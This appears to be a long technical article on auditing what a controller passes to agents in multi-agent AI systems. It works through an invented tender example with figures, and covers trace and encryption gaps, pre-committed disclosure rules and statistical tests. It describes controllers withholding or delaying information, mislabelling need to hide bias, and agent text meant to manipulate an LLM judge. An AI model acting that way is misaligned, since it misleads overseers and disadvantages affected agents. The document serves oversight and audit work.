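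A language model used as a judge can recognize that an input conveys an item even when the wording differs. It can also wrongly accept "inspection documents received" as conveying a defect, so the question it is given should state the specific claim, such as "could a reader learn from this text that repairs will cost about €18,000?" Text from agents may also contain instructions meant to manipulate the judge. Shah and Kathrotia recommend keeping the judge's prompt and output so that an auditor can inspect them.

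Shah and Kathrotia's experiment gives some idea of how much model checks add. They ran 240 multi-step tasks and introduced a fault into half of them. Some of these faults were user constraints dropped in compaction, with or without a change in identifiers such as names and codes. Fixed checks, such as comparing strings, found 110 of the 120 faults. The ten they missed were all constraints lost in paraphrase. Adding model checks brought the total to 118, and there were no false alarms with or without them. The result is encouraging, but Shah and Kathrotia designed the faults themselves, and most had nothing to do with whether a message conveyed a document.

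In Chun and Ahmed's study, the labelling model identified the kind of statement a passage made, and it agreed with human annotators on 92% of examples it had not seen. Deciding whether a passage conveys a particular fact is a different task, so an auditor can't assume the same accuracy. The auditor has to test the judge on a sample from the system under audit and report its misses and false matches separately.

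### How matching errors change the tender figures

In the tender example, the defect report affected Agent 3's lot in 80 tenders, and the controller delivered it in 48 of them (60%). Suppose that Agents 1 and 2 receive the original document and Agent 3 receives summaries. Hashing finds every delivery to Agents 1 and 2, but for Agent 3 the auditor relies on a matcher that misses 10% of true deliveries. The matcher finds about 43 of the 48, so Agent 3's measured rate is 54% instead of 60%. Agent 2's rate is 95% either way, so the missed deliveries alone widen the measured gap between the two agents from 35 to 41 percentage points.

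The error can also favour the operator. If the matcher finds all 48 deliveries but also counts vague summaries as deliveries in 8 of the 32 tenders where the fault did not reach Agent 3, the measured rate is 56 out of 80, or 70%.

Let *r* be the true delivery rate, *m* the share of true deliveries that the matcher misses, and *f* the share of non-deliveries that it wrongly counts. Then, on average:

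measured rate = *r*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *r*)*f*

With *r* = 0.6, *m* = 0.1 and *f* = 0, this gives 0.54. If *f* is also 0.1, the measured rate is 0.58, because the two errors partly cancel. An auditor who has estimated *m* and *f* from a hand-checked sample can work backwards:

*r* = (measured rate − *f*) / (1 − *m* − *f*)

The sample has to come from Agent 3's summaries, because the matcher's error rates on the original documents would be close to zero. The correction also recovers only the rate and can't identify the five tenders in which the matcher missed a delivery. The auditor needs to know which tenders those are before accusing anyone of withholding a particular report.

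It is better to read all the briefings when there are only 80 tenders. Chun and Ahmed's annotators took five to eight minutes per trace, so 80 would take about 7 to 11 hours. Model judges become necessary for thousands of deliveries, and even then people should check every case that the auditor plans to cite individually. Sending summaries to only one agent is also a difference in treatment, so the record should show the form in which each agent received the report.

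### What tracing tools record by default

Developers usually follow an agent's work through traces, which are made up of timed records of operations called spans. OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that sets common formats for traces. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* requires a span for a model call to name the operation and the provider. The span should normally also include details such as the model and the number of input and output tokens. The system instructions, the messages sent to the model, its replies, and the arguments and results of tool calls are optional. The conventions advise tracing tools not to capture instructions, inputs or outputs by default, but to let users switch this on.

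OpenTelemetry has good reasons not to record message content by default. The content is often large and may be sensitive, and the people who run a service don't necessarily have the right to read its users' data. For production systems, the conventions suggest storing content separately, under its own access controls, and putting a reference to it in the span. That would work well for an auditor. But under the default settings, an operator can see that Agent 3's model received, for example, 6,200 tokens at 11:42, but not what those tokens were.

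Even with content recording turned on, the log may not hold an exact copy of what the agent was given. The tools may let users filter or truncate messages, and an operator can install code that changes the content before the span records it. The token count offers a partial check. If the span records 6,200 input tokens and the stored text comes to 1,900, part of the input is missing from that text, though it may be material such as tool descriptions that the operator stores elsewhere. The check won't reveal a substitution of similar length.

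These conventions were still in development in April 2026. OpenTelemetry's *Generative AI semantic conventions* notes that they have since moved to their own repository. The move did not change the default, according to *opentelemetry genai semantic conventions*, a guide from the software vendor TrueFoundry. A newer event format can carry the chat history, inputs and outputs separately from the main trace, but it is also optional and not yet available in every programming language.

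Shah and Kathrotia compared OpenTelemetry-style spans with their own records. Checks based on the spans found 23.3% of the faults and wrongly flagged 35% of the fault-free runs. Checks based on their own records found 98.3% of the faults and wrongly flagged no fault-free runs. The comparison favours their records, which they built to catch these kinds of fault, but it still shows that a trace can cover every model call and omit most of what an auditor needs.

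### Encrypted instructions in OpenAI's Codex

Codex is OpenAI's coding agent, and its main agent can delegate parts of a job to subagents by sending them instructions. Developers could read these instructions in the session history until OpenAI merged a change on 5 June 2026 to encrypt them. According to Vaughan's *The Multi-Agent Auditability Gap*, when the main agent creates a subagent, sends it a message or gives it a further task, OpenAI's servers encrypt the text before returning it to the Codex program on the developer's machine. The program passes the encrypted text on, and OpenAI's servers decrypt it when the subagent's model processes it. The local history keeps the encrypted string and an empty field where the readable text used to be.

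The developer can still see when a delegation happened and what the subagent produced, but not the task or the context the main agent included. If a subagent breaks the tests, the developer can't tell whether it misread a sensible instruction or followed a bad one. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Codex now encrypts instructions between AI agents* adds that some handoffs failed because the system could not decrypt the message, sometimes even when both agents used the same model. In those cases, the history would contain a message that the subagent never read.

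The encryption applies only to some models. For a time, developers using GPT-5.5 could not turn it off, but OpenAI apparently moved that model back to readable messages. A Codex release on 14 July made the encrypted system compulsory for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra. GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest of the three, kept the older system, which leaves messages readable.

OpenAI had not explained the change when The Decoder reported it. Some developers suspect that the company wants to stop rivals from training their models on the messages, which is known as distillation. The Decoder considers privacy just as plausible, because OpenAI's interface already encrypts intermediate states to pass them between requests without storing readable text on its servers. Vaughan suggests that the encryption is meant to protect against attacks that trick a subagent into revealing its instructions. That explanation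 is less convincing, since the subagent's model reads the decrypted text and could still repeat it. Vaughan's earlier post, *Encrypted Subagent Delegation* (2026), suggests that OpenAI encrypts the instructions because they contain proprietary methods for coordinating agents.

Ignat Remizov, chief technology officer of the payment service Zolvat, opened GitHub issue #28058 on 13 June to ask for a readable audit copy. He proposed that the subagent still receive only the encrypted message, while the local history also keeps the task in plain text, up to 8 KiB. He published a modified version of Codex that does this. Vaughan argues that the design would preserve whatever protection OpenAI wants. This is plausible if the aim is privacy, because the copy would stay on the customer's machine. But if the aim is to prevent distillation, the copy would give a rival the text that OpenAI is trying to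 hide.

The audit copy would also have limits as a delivery record. At 8 KiB, or about 2,000 tokens of English, it would hold only part of a long briefing. In Vaughan's diagram of the proposal, the main agent's model supplies both the encrypted message and the readable copy. The program on the developer's machine can't decrypt the message, so it can't confirm that the two match. The same weakness affects one of Vaughan's workarounds, instructing the main agent to write each task into a file before delegating it. The file contains the main agent's own account of what it sends, and the model may not always follow the instruction.

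Issue #28058 was still open on 27 July, without an official response. In November 2026, OpenAI's documentation for its multi-agent service still described messages between agents as encrypted. That documentation covers the interface developers build on, not Codex. The service was then in beta for the whole GPT-5.6 family and three newer models, including GPT-6.2 Astra. Its records identify the sender and recipient of each message but contain an encrypted string in place of the text. Calls to the developer's own tools remain readable because the developer's application has to carry them out. An auditor can therefore show that a subagent received a document through one of those tools, but can't show that the main agent left a document out of the subagent's instructions.

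## Disclosure rules fixed before the run

The availability and delivery records let an auditor list what the controller withheld from Agent 3, but they don't show which of those items it should have sent. To determine that, the auditor needs a disclosure rule, a versioned statement of which items must, may or must not go to which agents. The operator has to fix the rule before the run, because an operator who writes it afterwards can fit it to whatever the controller did.

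### Why a reason given afterwards is weak evidence

Suppose an auditor asks why a defect report never reached Agent 3, and the operator answers that the report was confidential. That may be true, but the operator chose this reason after learning which document was missing, and it could also have called the report irrelevant, out of date, unverified, too long or a security risk. If each of these six reasons fits 30% of withheld documents by chance, independently of the others, at least one reason fits 1 − 0.7⁶, or about 88%, of them. An operator with a short list of stock reasons can therefore justify most omissions, whether or not it acted honestly.

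Logged reason codes are better evidence, but the controller still picks each code after seeing the document. A disclosure rule written before the document exists removes that choice.

*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017), a law review article by computer scientists and lawyers, makes a similar demand of automated decisions in general. Its minimum standard is procedural regularity, under which everyone faces the same procedure and nobody designed it to disadvantage a particular person. This requires, among other things, that the decision-maker reliably record the policy before knowing whom the decisions will concern. For the tenders, this means fixing the rule before the operator knows who will bid and which lots have faults.

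### What a rule has to contain

*1-2-3 Check*, a 2026 paper by Li, Sun and colleagues on privacy between agents, uses the theory of contextual integrity, which describes a flow of information by its type, subject, sender and recipient, and the terms on which it may pass. A disclosure rule needs all of these, as well as exceptions, a version and a time of adoption. An invented rule for the tenders, with the controller as sender, might look like this.

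| Part | Rule R-1, version 3 |
|---|---|
| Item class | Defect reports in the inspection database |
| Subject | The lots that the inspector entered in the report's "lots affected" field |
| Recipient | Every agent offering one of those lots |
| Force | Must |
| Condition | The report reaches the controller at least ten minutes before bidding closes |
| Form and deadline | Full text, within ten minutes of arrival |
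| Exception | The security team logged a quarantine of the report before the deadline |
| Adoption | 2 March 2026, 17:00; the first tender opens on 9 March |

Under the subject line, a fault "affects" a lot only if the inspector's field lists that lot. If the controller decided this for itself, it could avoid the duty to disclose by misreading the report. However, the rule would not apply to a report on a faulty batch of seals that concerns lot 3 but doesn't list it. Requiring the full text lets the auditor confirm each delivery with a content hash.

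The choice between "may" and "must not" also changes the number of breaches. In the 200 tenders, the controller sent the report 52 times to agents whose lots it did not affect (4 times to Agent 1 and 24 times each to Agents 2 and 3). All 52 deliveries are breaches if the rules forbid them, and none are if the rules allow them. The rules also need a default for items they don't mention. Without one, a controller can withhold a new kind of document, such as a recall notice, without breaking a rule.

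### Auditable claims and their three verdicts

An operator might claim that "the controller passes the defect report to every agent whose lot it affects". Under Zhao's definition, a claim about an AI agent is auditable when someone has specified four things:

- the policy and its version
- the actions and period that the claim covers
- the required records, which the auditor must be able to obtain from named writers
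- the decision rule that turns the records into a verdict

The operator's sentence contains none of these. To make it auditable, the operator can name R-1, version 3, and limit the claim to the 200 tenders. The records are the inspector's database, the availability and delivery records that the operator's harness writes, and the logs of what entered the models of Agents 2 and 3, which their own companies keep. The revised claim is narrower because it leaves out reports that arrive in the last ten minutes. Zhao's main example is narrowed in the same way, from "a person approves every external email" to a claim about emails with attachments in one month.

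Zhao's decision rule has three verdicts. A claim that every action meets a policy is *contradicted* when the records establish that one authentic action within the claim's scope violated the policy. If the violation is that something is missing, the record that should contain it must be complete for the period. The claim is *supported* when the evidence shows that the records captured every action within its scope and that each action met the policy. Otherwise the claim is *undecidable*, and the auditor names the missing record.

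The defect report affected an agent's lot 340 times (180 for Agent 1 and 80 each for Agents 2 and 3). This example assumes that every report arrived in time and that the security team logged no quarantine. The controller made 295 of the 340 required deliveries and missed 45 (9 to Agent 1, 4 to Agent 2 and 32 to Agent 3). Any one of the 45 contradicts the claim, provided the delivery record is complete for that tender. If the log covering six of them is lost, those six are undecidable, but the other 39 still contradict the claim. If the records had shown all 340 deliveries, the auditor would still have needed evidence that they included every affected lot, which an incomplete log cannot provide.

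The verdict "contradicted" is blunt, because a single error in 340 deliveries would also have produced it. Zhao deliberately leaves out materiality, the auditor's term for whether an error is large enough to matter. An operator can allow for some errors by claiming instead that each agent receives at least 95% of the reports it is due. That claim holds for Agents 1 and 2, which received exactly 95%, but fails for Agent 3, which received 60%. A claim that the controller makes at least 85% of all required deliveries would hide Agent 3's shortfall, because it would be true overall (295 of 340, or 87%).

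For the same reason, Zhao advises auditors to agree on the decision rule with the operator before examining any records. The method adapts the preconditions accountants check before accepting an assurance engagement, but nobody has yet tested it on agents with known violations. No standard supplies the rule, either. An Internet Engineering Task Force draft on the identity of AI agents calls for versioned, reviewable policies but leaves their content to each deployment.

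### Fixing the rule in advance

If the rule contains nothing sensitive, the operator can send it to all bidders before the first tender. Each bidder then has a dated copy that the operator cannot change. But some rules have to stay secret. A bidder who knows exactly which documents trigger a security quarantine could write a document that avoids quarantine. A rule may also reveal confidential terms between the operator and a supplier.

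A cryptographic commitment fixes a secret rule without revealing it. Kroll and colleagues compare it to a document in a sealed envelope. Before the run, the operator puts the rule through a program that produces two short strings, the commitment and an opening key, and publishes only the commitment. After the run, the operator gives the rule and the key to the auditor, who checks that they match the commitment. The operator can't find a different rule and key that would also match. A typical commitment is 128 or 256 bytes long, however long the rule is.

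The commitment also needs a date that the operator doesn't control. Kroll and colleagues suggest publishing it in a newspaper or in the Federal Register, the US government's daily journal. A timestamping service or the bidders would also work. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* (2017) proposes a protocol built on blockchain tools in which both the records and the rules can stay secret and nobody can backdate an entry.

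A dishonest operator can get around a commitment in two ways. It can commit to nonsense, or lose the key, so that it can't show what the rule was. Kroll and colleagues point out that an oversight body would then know the operator had misbehaved, though not how, and could assume the worst about the missing rule. US courts may do the same when a party deliberately destroys electronic evidence. The operator can also publish commitments to ten rules and open only the one that fits what the controller did. To prevent this, whoever records the commitment dates should accept only one commitment per run or require the operator to open them all.

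### Proving that one secret rule applied to everyone

A commitment shows that a rule existed on a certain date, but not that the controller applied it, and opening the commitment reveals the rule. A zero-knowledge proof addresses both problems by letting someone prove a statement about secret data without revealing the data. For example, a contractor could prove that she paid enough tax on her sales without disclosing her prices.

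In Kroll and colleagues' scheme, the decision-maker publishes three commitments for each case:

- A, to the policy
- B, to the inputs in that case
- C, to the decision

The operator then proves in zero knowledge that applying rule A to inputs B gives decision C. In a tender, B would include the lots named in the defect report and the lot that the agent offers, and C would be "send" or "do not send". Agent 3's company could check the proof without seeing the rule or the report. If every proof refers to the same A, the operator has applied a single policy to all the agents. A court can later order the operator to open the commitments. Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski (2023) also combine a commitment to a hidden mechanism with a zero-knowledge proof that its owner evaluated it properly.

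The scheme requires a policy that a program can apply exactly, so an instruction such as "use your judgement" would not qualify. Kroll and colleagues add that the methods can be inefficient for some applications. A more realistic design is therefore for a small program in the harness to apply the fixed rules and prove that it did so, and for the language model to decide only on items the rules leave open.

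The proof also does not establish that the inputs are true. If the controller enters "lot 3 not affected" in B, the proof that it had no duty to send the report is valid even if the lot was affected. The auditor therefore has to compare B with the inspector's own copy.

A uniform policy can also single someone out. Kroll and colleagues give the example of a tax audit formula that adds weight for a certain postal code, gender and birth month, which may be enough to identify one person. A rule that delays reports on "lots stored in warehouse 7" would do the same if only Agent 3 used that warehouse. In simpler cases, the operator could use a zero-knowledge proof to show that the decision would have been the same if the agent had belonged to another company, much as a lender could prove that a credit score does not depend on gender. That test would miss the warehouse rule, which never mentions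 the company. In *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, a reply to Kroll and colleagues, Kim (2017) argues that constraints set in advance cannot guarantee the absence of bias, because bias often comes from broader social processes and not from the code.

### Vague rules, emergencies and changes during a run

An auditor can do little with a rule like "share what is relevant", because almost any omission is compatible with some view of relevance. Operators will be tempted to write such rules anyway, because they use language models for judgements that they cannot spell out. Zhao says the method cannot check rules about meaning, such as "discloses no identifying information", because the fields of a record cannot show whether an agent followed them.

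One remedy is to name judges in advance, for example two inspectors who don't know which agent was involved and who must agree that a bidder would have wanted the document. Their verdict is then on record, although it is still an opinion. Another is to write narrow "must" rules for the few kinds of item that matter most and leave the rest to the controller's discretion. Most of what the controller withholds then can't be audited, but an exact rule about defect reports is more useful than a general rule too vague for anyone to break.

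Disclosure rules need an emergency exception so that a controller that finds a malicious instruction hidden in a report can stop it from spreading. But if the controller can declare the emergency itself, it can excuse any omission. Zhao's condition about absences suggests a way to draft the exception. R-1 requires the security team to make a log entry before the deadline. If that team's log is complete and has no such entry, the exception did not apply and the omission is a breach, whatever the controller suspected.

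Suppose the operator attributes 12 of Agent 3's 32 missing reports to quarantines, and the security log has timely entries for 7 of them. The other 5 are breaches, as are the 20 the operator didn't try to excuse, for a total of 25. If the security log is missing for the hours that cover 3 of the 5, those 3 become undecidable and 22 breaches remain. The rule should also limit how long a quarantine lasts and require the controller to deliver the report when the quarantine ends. Otherwise, a two-minute alarm could keep a report from an agent permanently.

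Operators also change rules during a run, often for good reasons. Suppose a defect report marked "preliminary" arrives at 09:31, and at 09:35 the operator adopts version 4 of the rules, which exempts preliminary reports from disclosure. At 09:40 the controller briefs Agent 3 and leaves out the report. The omission complies with version 4, but the operator may have written that version because of the report. It is safer to judge each item by the version in force when it arrived, and to have new versions take effect only after a delay. Each decision in the log should carry a version number, and a claim about 200 tenders handled under two versions should be split into two claims, one for each version.

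A system's behaviour can change without a new version number. Kroll and colleagues note that systems which learn from each decision can make a disclosed rule obsolete before anyone analyses it. A controller with long-term memory has the same problem if it records after the 80th tender that "Agent 3 ignores defect reports" and stops sending them to that agent. The written rule stays the same, so the auditor has to check the deliveries against it rather than rely on the operator's statement that the rule never changed.

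### An experiment with privacy rules between agents

Rules that restrict information can serve everyone involved. Li and colleagues tested such rules on ConfAIde, a set of simulated meetings. In each meeting, three people discuss public matters and a secret about a fourth person before that person joins. The system has to write a summary that includes the public matters and leaves out the secret. One agent extracts the events from the transcript, a checker sorts them into private and public, and a third agent writes the summary. Li and colleagues compared two visibility rules for the checker, which passed on either everything, with the private items labelled, or only the public items.

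| Model | Design | Leaks the secret | Omits public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | One agent | 23.0% | 12.0% |
| GPT-4o | One agent, told to work through the same steps | 2.0% | 32.5% |
| GPT-4o | Three agents, private items labelled | 5.0% | 20.0% |
| GPT-4o | Three agents, public items only | 15.0% | 9.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | One agent | 29.5% | 23.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | One agent, told to work through the same steps | 3.0% | 27.5% |
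| Llama 3.1 70B | Three agents, private items labelled | 24.0% | 23.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Three agents, public items only | 3.0% | 19.5% |

In all of these designs, the agent that wrote the summary could also read the transcript. GPT-4o got its best overall result, with 8.5% leaks and 10.0% omissions, when the writer had no transcript and the private items were labelled. When the writer had only the supposedly public items, GPT-4o still leaked the secret in 15.0% of cases, so the checker must have let the secret through. A visibility rule therefore protects a secret only if the agent that applies it recognises the secret.

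A single GPT-4o agent that worked through the same steps leaked less than any three-agent design, but it left out about a third of the public information. An auditor who checked only the "must not" part of the rule would have ranked the single agent first. Because a controller could also follow every "must not" rule by sending nothing, its rules need to state what it must send.

Li and colleagues also ran the three-agent designs on PrivacyLens, which tests whether agents protect sensitive data when they use tools such as email. For GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, the share of actions that preserved privacy rose by 15 to 19 percentage points, while average helpfulness fell only from 2.56 to 2.53 on a scale of 0 to 3. The paper appeared in 2026, but the models date from 2024 and 2025, so current models may have quite different error rates. The restriction is cooperative because it serves the shared task.

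### A disclosed and obeyed rule can still mislead

A controller can follow a published rule exactly and still steer the agents, if the operator designed the rule for that purpose. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the standard example. A prosecutor wants a judge to convict as often as possible. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, but he must by law report the full result, and the judge knows how he designed the investigation.

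Without any evidence, the judge acquits everyone. If the investigation always revealed the truth, she would convict 30%. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that always reports "guilty" for guilty defendants and reports "guilty" with probability 3/7 for innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, all 30 guilty ones and 30 of the 70 innocent ones get a "guilty" report. The judge knows that such a report is right half the time, which is just enough for her to convict, so she convicts all 60.

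She reasons without error but decides correctly in only 70 cases out of 100, the same number as if she had acquitted everyone without hearing any evidence. The investigation didn't make her decisions more accurate, even though the prosecutor disclosed its design and reported every result.

The same numbers can apply to a tender. Suppose Agent 3's lot is faulty in 30 of 100 tenders, and Agent 3 withdraws when the chance of a fault is at least 50%. Agent 1 gains whenever Agent 3 withdraws. The operator publishes a rule that the controller must warn every agent whose lot scores below 80 on inspection and must not pass on any other result. All 30 faulty lots score below 80, and so do 30 of the 70 sound ones. Agent 3 withdraws after each of its 60 warnings, while with the full reports it would have withdrawn 30 times. The controller followed its rule for every agent in every tender, but the operator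 gained and Agent 3 missed 30 tenders in which its lot was sound.

If the controller followed the rule, the auditor therefore needs to examine the decisions of whoever wrote it. The threshold of 80 may come from an industry safety standard, which would leave little to object to, or someone at the operator may have looked at past scores and picked the number that produced the most withdrawals. To tell these apart, the auditor needs the drafts of the rule, the names of the people who proposed them and the data they had. The auditor can also ask what drawbacks there would have been to sending the score itself.

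Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the sender can't conceal a result once it has one. Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, drop part of this assumption. Their sender publicly commits to one test and must report its result, but can then run more tests in private and disclose only the results it likes. Drug companies are in this position when they register some trials in advance and run others after approval. The extra tests can hurt the sender, because a receiver who doesn't know how many there were may suspect it is hiding bad results. If the receiver knows the maximum number, the sender can remove this suspicion by running that many uninformative tests and disclosing every one. The prosecutor in the example has no use for extra tests, since a "guilty" report already gets him the conviction. A market operator might have a use for them, so a disclosure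 rule should cover every inspection the controller obtains, not just the scheduled one. A full query log would also help an honest operator prove that it held nothing back.

### Swapping messages without changing their totals

Outsiders often can't see whether a sender follows its rule, but they can see the totals, such as how many of each grade a university awards. Lin and Liu (2022), in *Credible Persuasion*, ask what a sender can get away with when the receiver sees only how often each message occurs. In their example, a used-car seller has 30 good cars and 70 bad ones, and a buyer wants a car only if it is at least as likely to be good as bad. The seller promises to pass all the good cars and 30 of the bad ones, and to fail the other 40. Buyers would then buy the 60 cars that pass.

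If the buyers trust the promise, the seller can do better by breaking it. She fails all 30 good cars and passes 60 bad ones. The totals are still 60 passes and 40 fails, so the buyers notice nothing, and she sells as many cars as before. But she now keeps the good cars, which are worth more to her unsold than bad ones. In Lin and Liu's numbers, every sale is worth 2 to her, an unsold good car 1 and an unsold bad car 0, so the swap raises her payoff from 120 to 150. Buyers who foresee this ignore the grades and buy nothing.

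Lin and Liu call a disclosure policy credible if the sender can't gain by switching to another policy with the same message totals. For a single swap between a good car that the seller would sell and a bad one that she would keep, let *u* be her payoff. The policy passes the test if

*u*(good, sold) + *u*(bad, kept) ≥ *u*(good, kept) + *u*(bad, sold)

For the used cars, the left side is 2 + 0 = 2 and the right side is 1 + 2 = 3, so the seller gains by swapping. The full condition also covers longer chains of swaps. Suppose a school wants employers to hire its students, and gains 2 from placing a strong student but only 1 from placing a weak one. It passes the test because 2 + 0 is more than 0 + 1. A sender that gains the same amount either way, like the prosecutor, has no reason to swap, so all its policies are credible. "Credible" means only that the sender has no incentive to cheat on the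 policy, which may still lead a judge to convict 30 innocent people.

In the tender with inspection warnings, the operator probably has a reason to swap. A rival with a sound lot is a stronger competitor than one with a faulty lot, so Agent 1 gains more when that stronger rival withdraws. The controller could warn Agent 3 about 60 of the 70 sound lots and none of the 30 faulty ones. A monthly report of "60 warnings in 100 tenders" would be accurate, and a controller that had followed the rule would produce the same report.

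Summaries can still be useful if they compare messages with the facts, which a count of messages does not do. *Persuasion for the long run* finds that a sender who deals with many receivers over time can become credible by maintaining a public record of its accuracy, and that coarse statistics can support this better than full feedback. To detect a swap in the tenders, the auditor needs a log that links every tender, with or without a warning, to the inspection score for that lot.

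## Comparing what different agents were given

Comparing what different agents received helps auditors assess how a controller handles information that disclosure rules don't cover. It also helps show whether a controller that broke a rule is careless with everyone or only with some agents. If Agent 2 nearly always received the defect reports on its own lots and Agent 3 often didn't, a general habit of writing short briefings can't explain the difference.

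### Same position, different treatment

Differential restriction means withholding from one agent an item that the controller gives to another agent in the same relevant position. The controller restricts item *x* differentially between agents *i* and *j* at time *t* if

- *i* and *j* are in the same relevant position with respect to *x*,
- the controller has passed *x* to *j*, so that *x* is in D(j,t), and
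- *x* is in W(i,t).

Both sets depend on *t*, so a delay also meets the conditions. If a report reaches Agent 2 at 09:35 and Agent 3 at 11:50, the conditions hold between those times. The delivery record has to name the channel, because if Agent 2 found the report with its own tools, the controller did not favour it.

An agent's relevant position consists of the facts that would justify giving it an item or withholding it. A security agent's role lets it read quarantined documents that a bidder must not see. A company that has signed a confidentiality agreement has clearance for documents that other companies can't read. A subagent whose task is to check delivery dates has no use for a defect report. Treating agents differently on these grounds is not differential restriction.

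An agent's position does not include its owner, because the auditor is testing whether the owner affected the agent's treatment. Some items belong to one company, so Agent 2 may read its own draft bid and Agent 3 may not. This difference follows from a neutral rule that every agent may read its own company's drafts. To check any other justification, the auditor can imagine that the two companies swap roles, clearances and tasks. If their treatment would also swap, the justification rests on position.

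The definition does not depend on motive, so an outdated address list can cause differential restriction. If a controller withholds a report from every bidder, that is not differential restriction, however harmful it is.

### What to record before each decision

A fair comparison needs five facts about each agent. These invented entries describe Agent 3 in one tender.

| Attribute | Entry | Best source |
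|---|---|---|
| Role | Bidder, offering lot 3 | Tender registration |
| Need | Defect report 419 affects lot 3 | The inspector's "lots affected" field |
| Permissions | May read defect reports, may not read other companies' drafts | Access settings and contracts |
| Ownership | Company C, no tie to the operator | Company register |
| Timing | Report arrived 09:31, bid due 11:55 | Event counter and tender schedule |

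The record includes ownership because the auditor sorts the agents by it. Ownership can be indirect, for instance if the operator holds shares in Agent 2's company or earns a commission on its sales.

The system should write all five entries before the controller decides what to send. It can record role, permissions and ownership when the tender opens. It should record need after a report arrives but before the first message about it goes out, because nobody knows which lots the report affects until then. An entry written later is as weak as any other reason given after the decision.

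### The tender figures

| Agent | Received the report, all tenders | Report affects the agent's lot | Report does not affect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 175 of 200 (87.5%) | 171 of 180 (95%) | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| 2 | 100 of 200 (50%) | 76 of 80 (95%) | 24 of 120 (20%) |
| 3 | 72 of 200 (36%) | 48 of 80 (60%) | 24 of 120 (20%) |

Over all 200 tenders, the controller seems to favour its operator's agent heavily over both rivals. But Agents 1 and 2 have identical rates once the auditor separates the tenders by whether the report affected the agent's lot. The raw gap of 37.5 percentage points between them exists only because the reports affected Agent 1's lot in 90% of tenders and Agent 2's in 40%:

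Agent 1: 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 20% = 87.5%

Agent 2: 0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 20% = 50%

The reports affected Agent 3's lots exactly as often as Agent 2's, so the same explanation doesn't apply. Agent 3 received reports about its own lots at a rate 35 percentage points lower than Agent 2 did. At Agent 2's rate, it would have received 76 of these reports, 28 more than it did.

Raw rates can also hide a gap. If the reports had affected Agent 3's lot in 150 tenders and the controller had treated it just as badly, Agent 3 would have received 90 of those reports and 10 of the other 50. Its raw rate would have been 50%, the same as Agent 2's.

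Separating the tenders by need still doesn't account for what the controller did before it had a report. A controller that searches the inspection database more thoroughly for Agent 1's lots will find more faults in them, which may partly explain the difference between 180 and 80 affected lots. An auditor could use the query log to check whether the searches were equally thorough.

### Whether chance could explain the gap

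The two-proportion test compares a gap with the variation that chance would produce if the controller delivered reports to both agents at the same underlying rate. Let *p₂* and *p₃* be the delivery rates of Agents 2 and 3, *n₂* and *n₃* their numbers of affected lots, and *p* the rate for both agents together. Then

*z* = (*p₂* − *p₃*) / √(*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n₂* + 1/*n₃*))

Together, the two agents received 124 of 160 reports, so *p* = 0.775. With 80 lots each, the denominator is about 0.066 and *z* is 0.35 / 0.066, or about 5.3. Chance alone would produce a gap this large, in either direction, about once in nine million audits. The 95% confidence interval for the true gap runs from about 23 to 47 percentage points.

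With the same rates in only 8 lots each, the denominator grows to about 0.21 and *z* falls to about 1.7, which chance would match or exceed about 9% of the time. Even that overstates the evidence, because the formula is an approximation that works poorly for small numbers. For the nearest whole counts, 8 of 8 reports for Agent 2 and 5 of 8 for Agent 3, Fisher's exact test gives 20%. An auditor with so few lots can neither accuse the operator nor clear it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap as small as 95% versus 90%, an auditor needs about 430 affected lots per agent, or more than 1,000 tenders at the rate in the example.

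The test also assumes that the controller decided each case separately. If one wrong entry in its memory caused all 32 omissions, the omissions are closer to one event than to 32, and *z* overstates the evidence. The auditor should check whether the omissions cluster in time or began with a software update. Errors in matching items to deliveries can also distort the rates.

Tenders in which the same report affected the lots of both Agent 2 and Agent 3 allow a closer comparison. Suppose there were 20 of these. Both agents received the report in 11, only Agent 2 received it in 8, and only Agent 3 received it in 1. If the controller treated the two alike, each agent would be equally likely to be the one that received the report in each of the 9 one-sided tenders, and a split at least as uneven as 8 to 1 would occur about 4% of the time. This is weaker evidence than a *z* of 5.3, but the report's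 length, its arrival time and the controller's workload can't explain the split because they were the same for both agents.

An auditor who makes many comparisons will find some gaps by chance. Three agents form three pairs, so ten kinds of document give 30 comparisons. If each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, independently of the others, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons, so with 30 comparisons a gap needs a *z* of at least 3.1. Agent 3's gap would pass even with 20 agents and 50 kinds of document, which give 9,500 comparisons and a required *z* of about 4.6.

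The correction makes real but modest gaps harder to establish, so the auditor should make few comparisons and agree on them with the operator in advance. Otherwise either side can pick out the one pair of agents that supports its case. Dividing the data by many attributes also leaves too few cases in each group. Five attributes with three possible values each produce 243 groups, more than the number of tenders.

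### When the controller decides who needs what

In the tenders, the inspector records which lots a report affects. If the controller recorded this instead, it could hide the gap. Marking 30 of Agent 3's 32 missing reports as irrelevant to its lot would leave 50 relevant reports, 48 of them delivered. That is 96%, slightly better than Agent 2's rate. The controller could do this without planning to deceive anyone, because a bias that leads it to withhold reports from Agent 3 may also lead it to underrate what Agent 3 needs.

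Ignoring need would not solve the problem, because it would bring back the gap between Agents 1 and 2, which has an innocent explanation. The auditor can safely compare agents with the same need if the inspector determined that need, but if the controller did, the auditor should test that decision in the same way as a delivery. People who can't see the agents' names can judge a sample of reports, and the auditor can count how often the controller's labels differ from their judgments. If the controller wrongly marked 30 of 80 reports as irrelevant for Agent 3 and 2 of 80 for Agent 2, the gap between those agents now appears in the labels instead of the deliveries.

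Roles are harder to handle because they do change what an agent needs. A subagent that only proofreads a bid doesn't need the defect report, but the orchestrator chose to make it a proofreader. The auditor therefore has to compare how the orchestrator assigned roles among agents that could have filled any of them.

### Repeating a decision with only the identity changed

A paired test avoids much of this difficulty. The auditor repeats a decision with only the recipient's identity changed and sees whether the delivery changes too:

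1. Restore the snapshot of what the controller had, along with the same model version, settings and harness.
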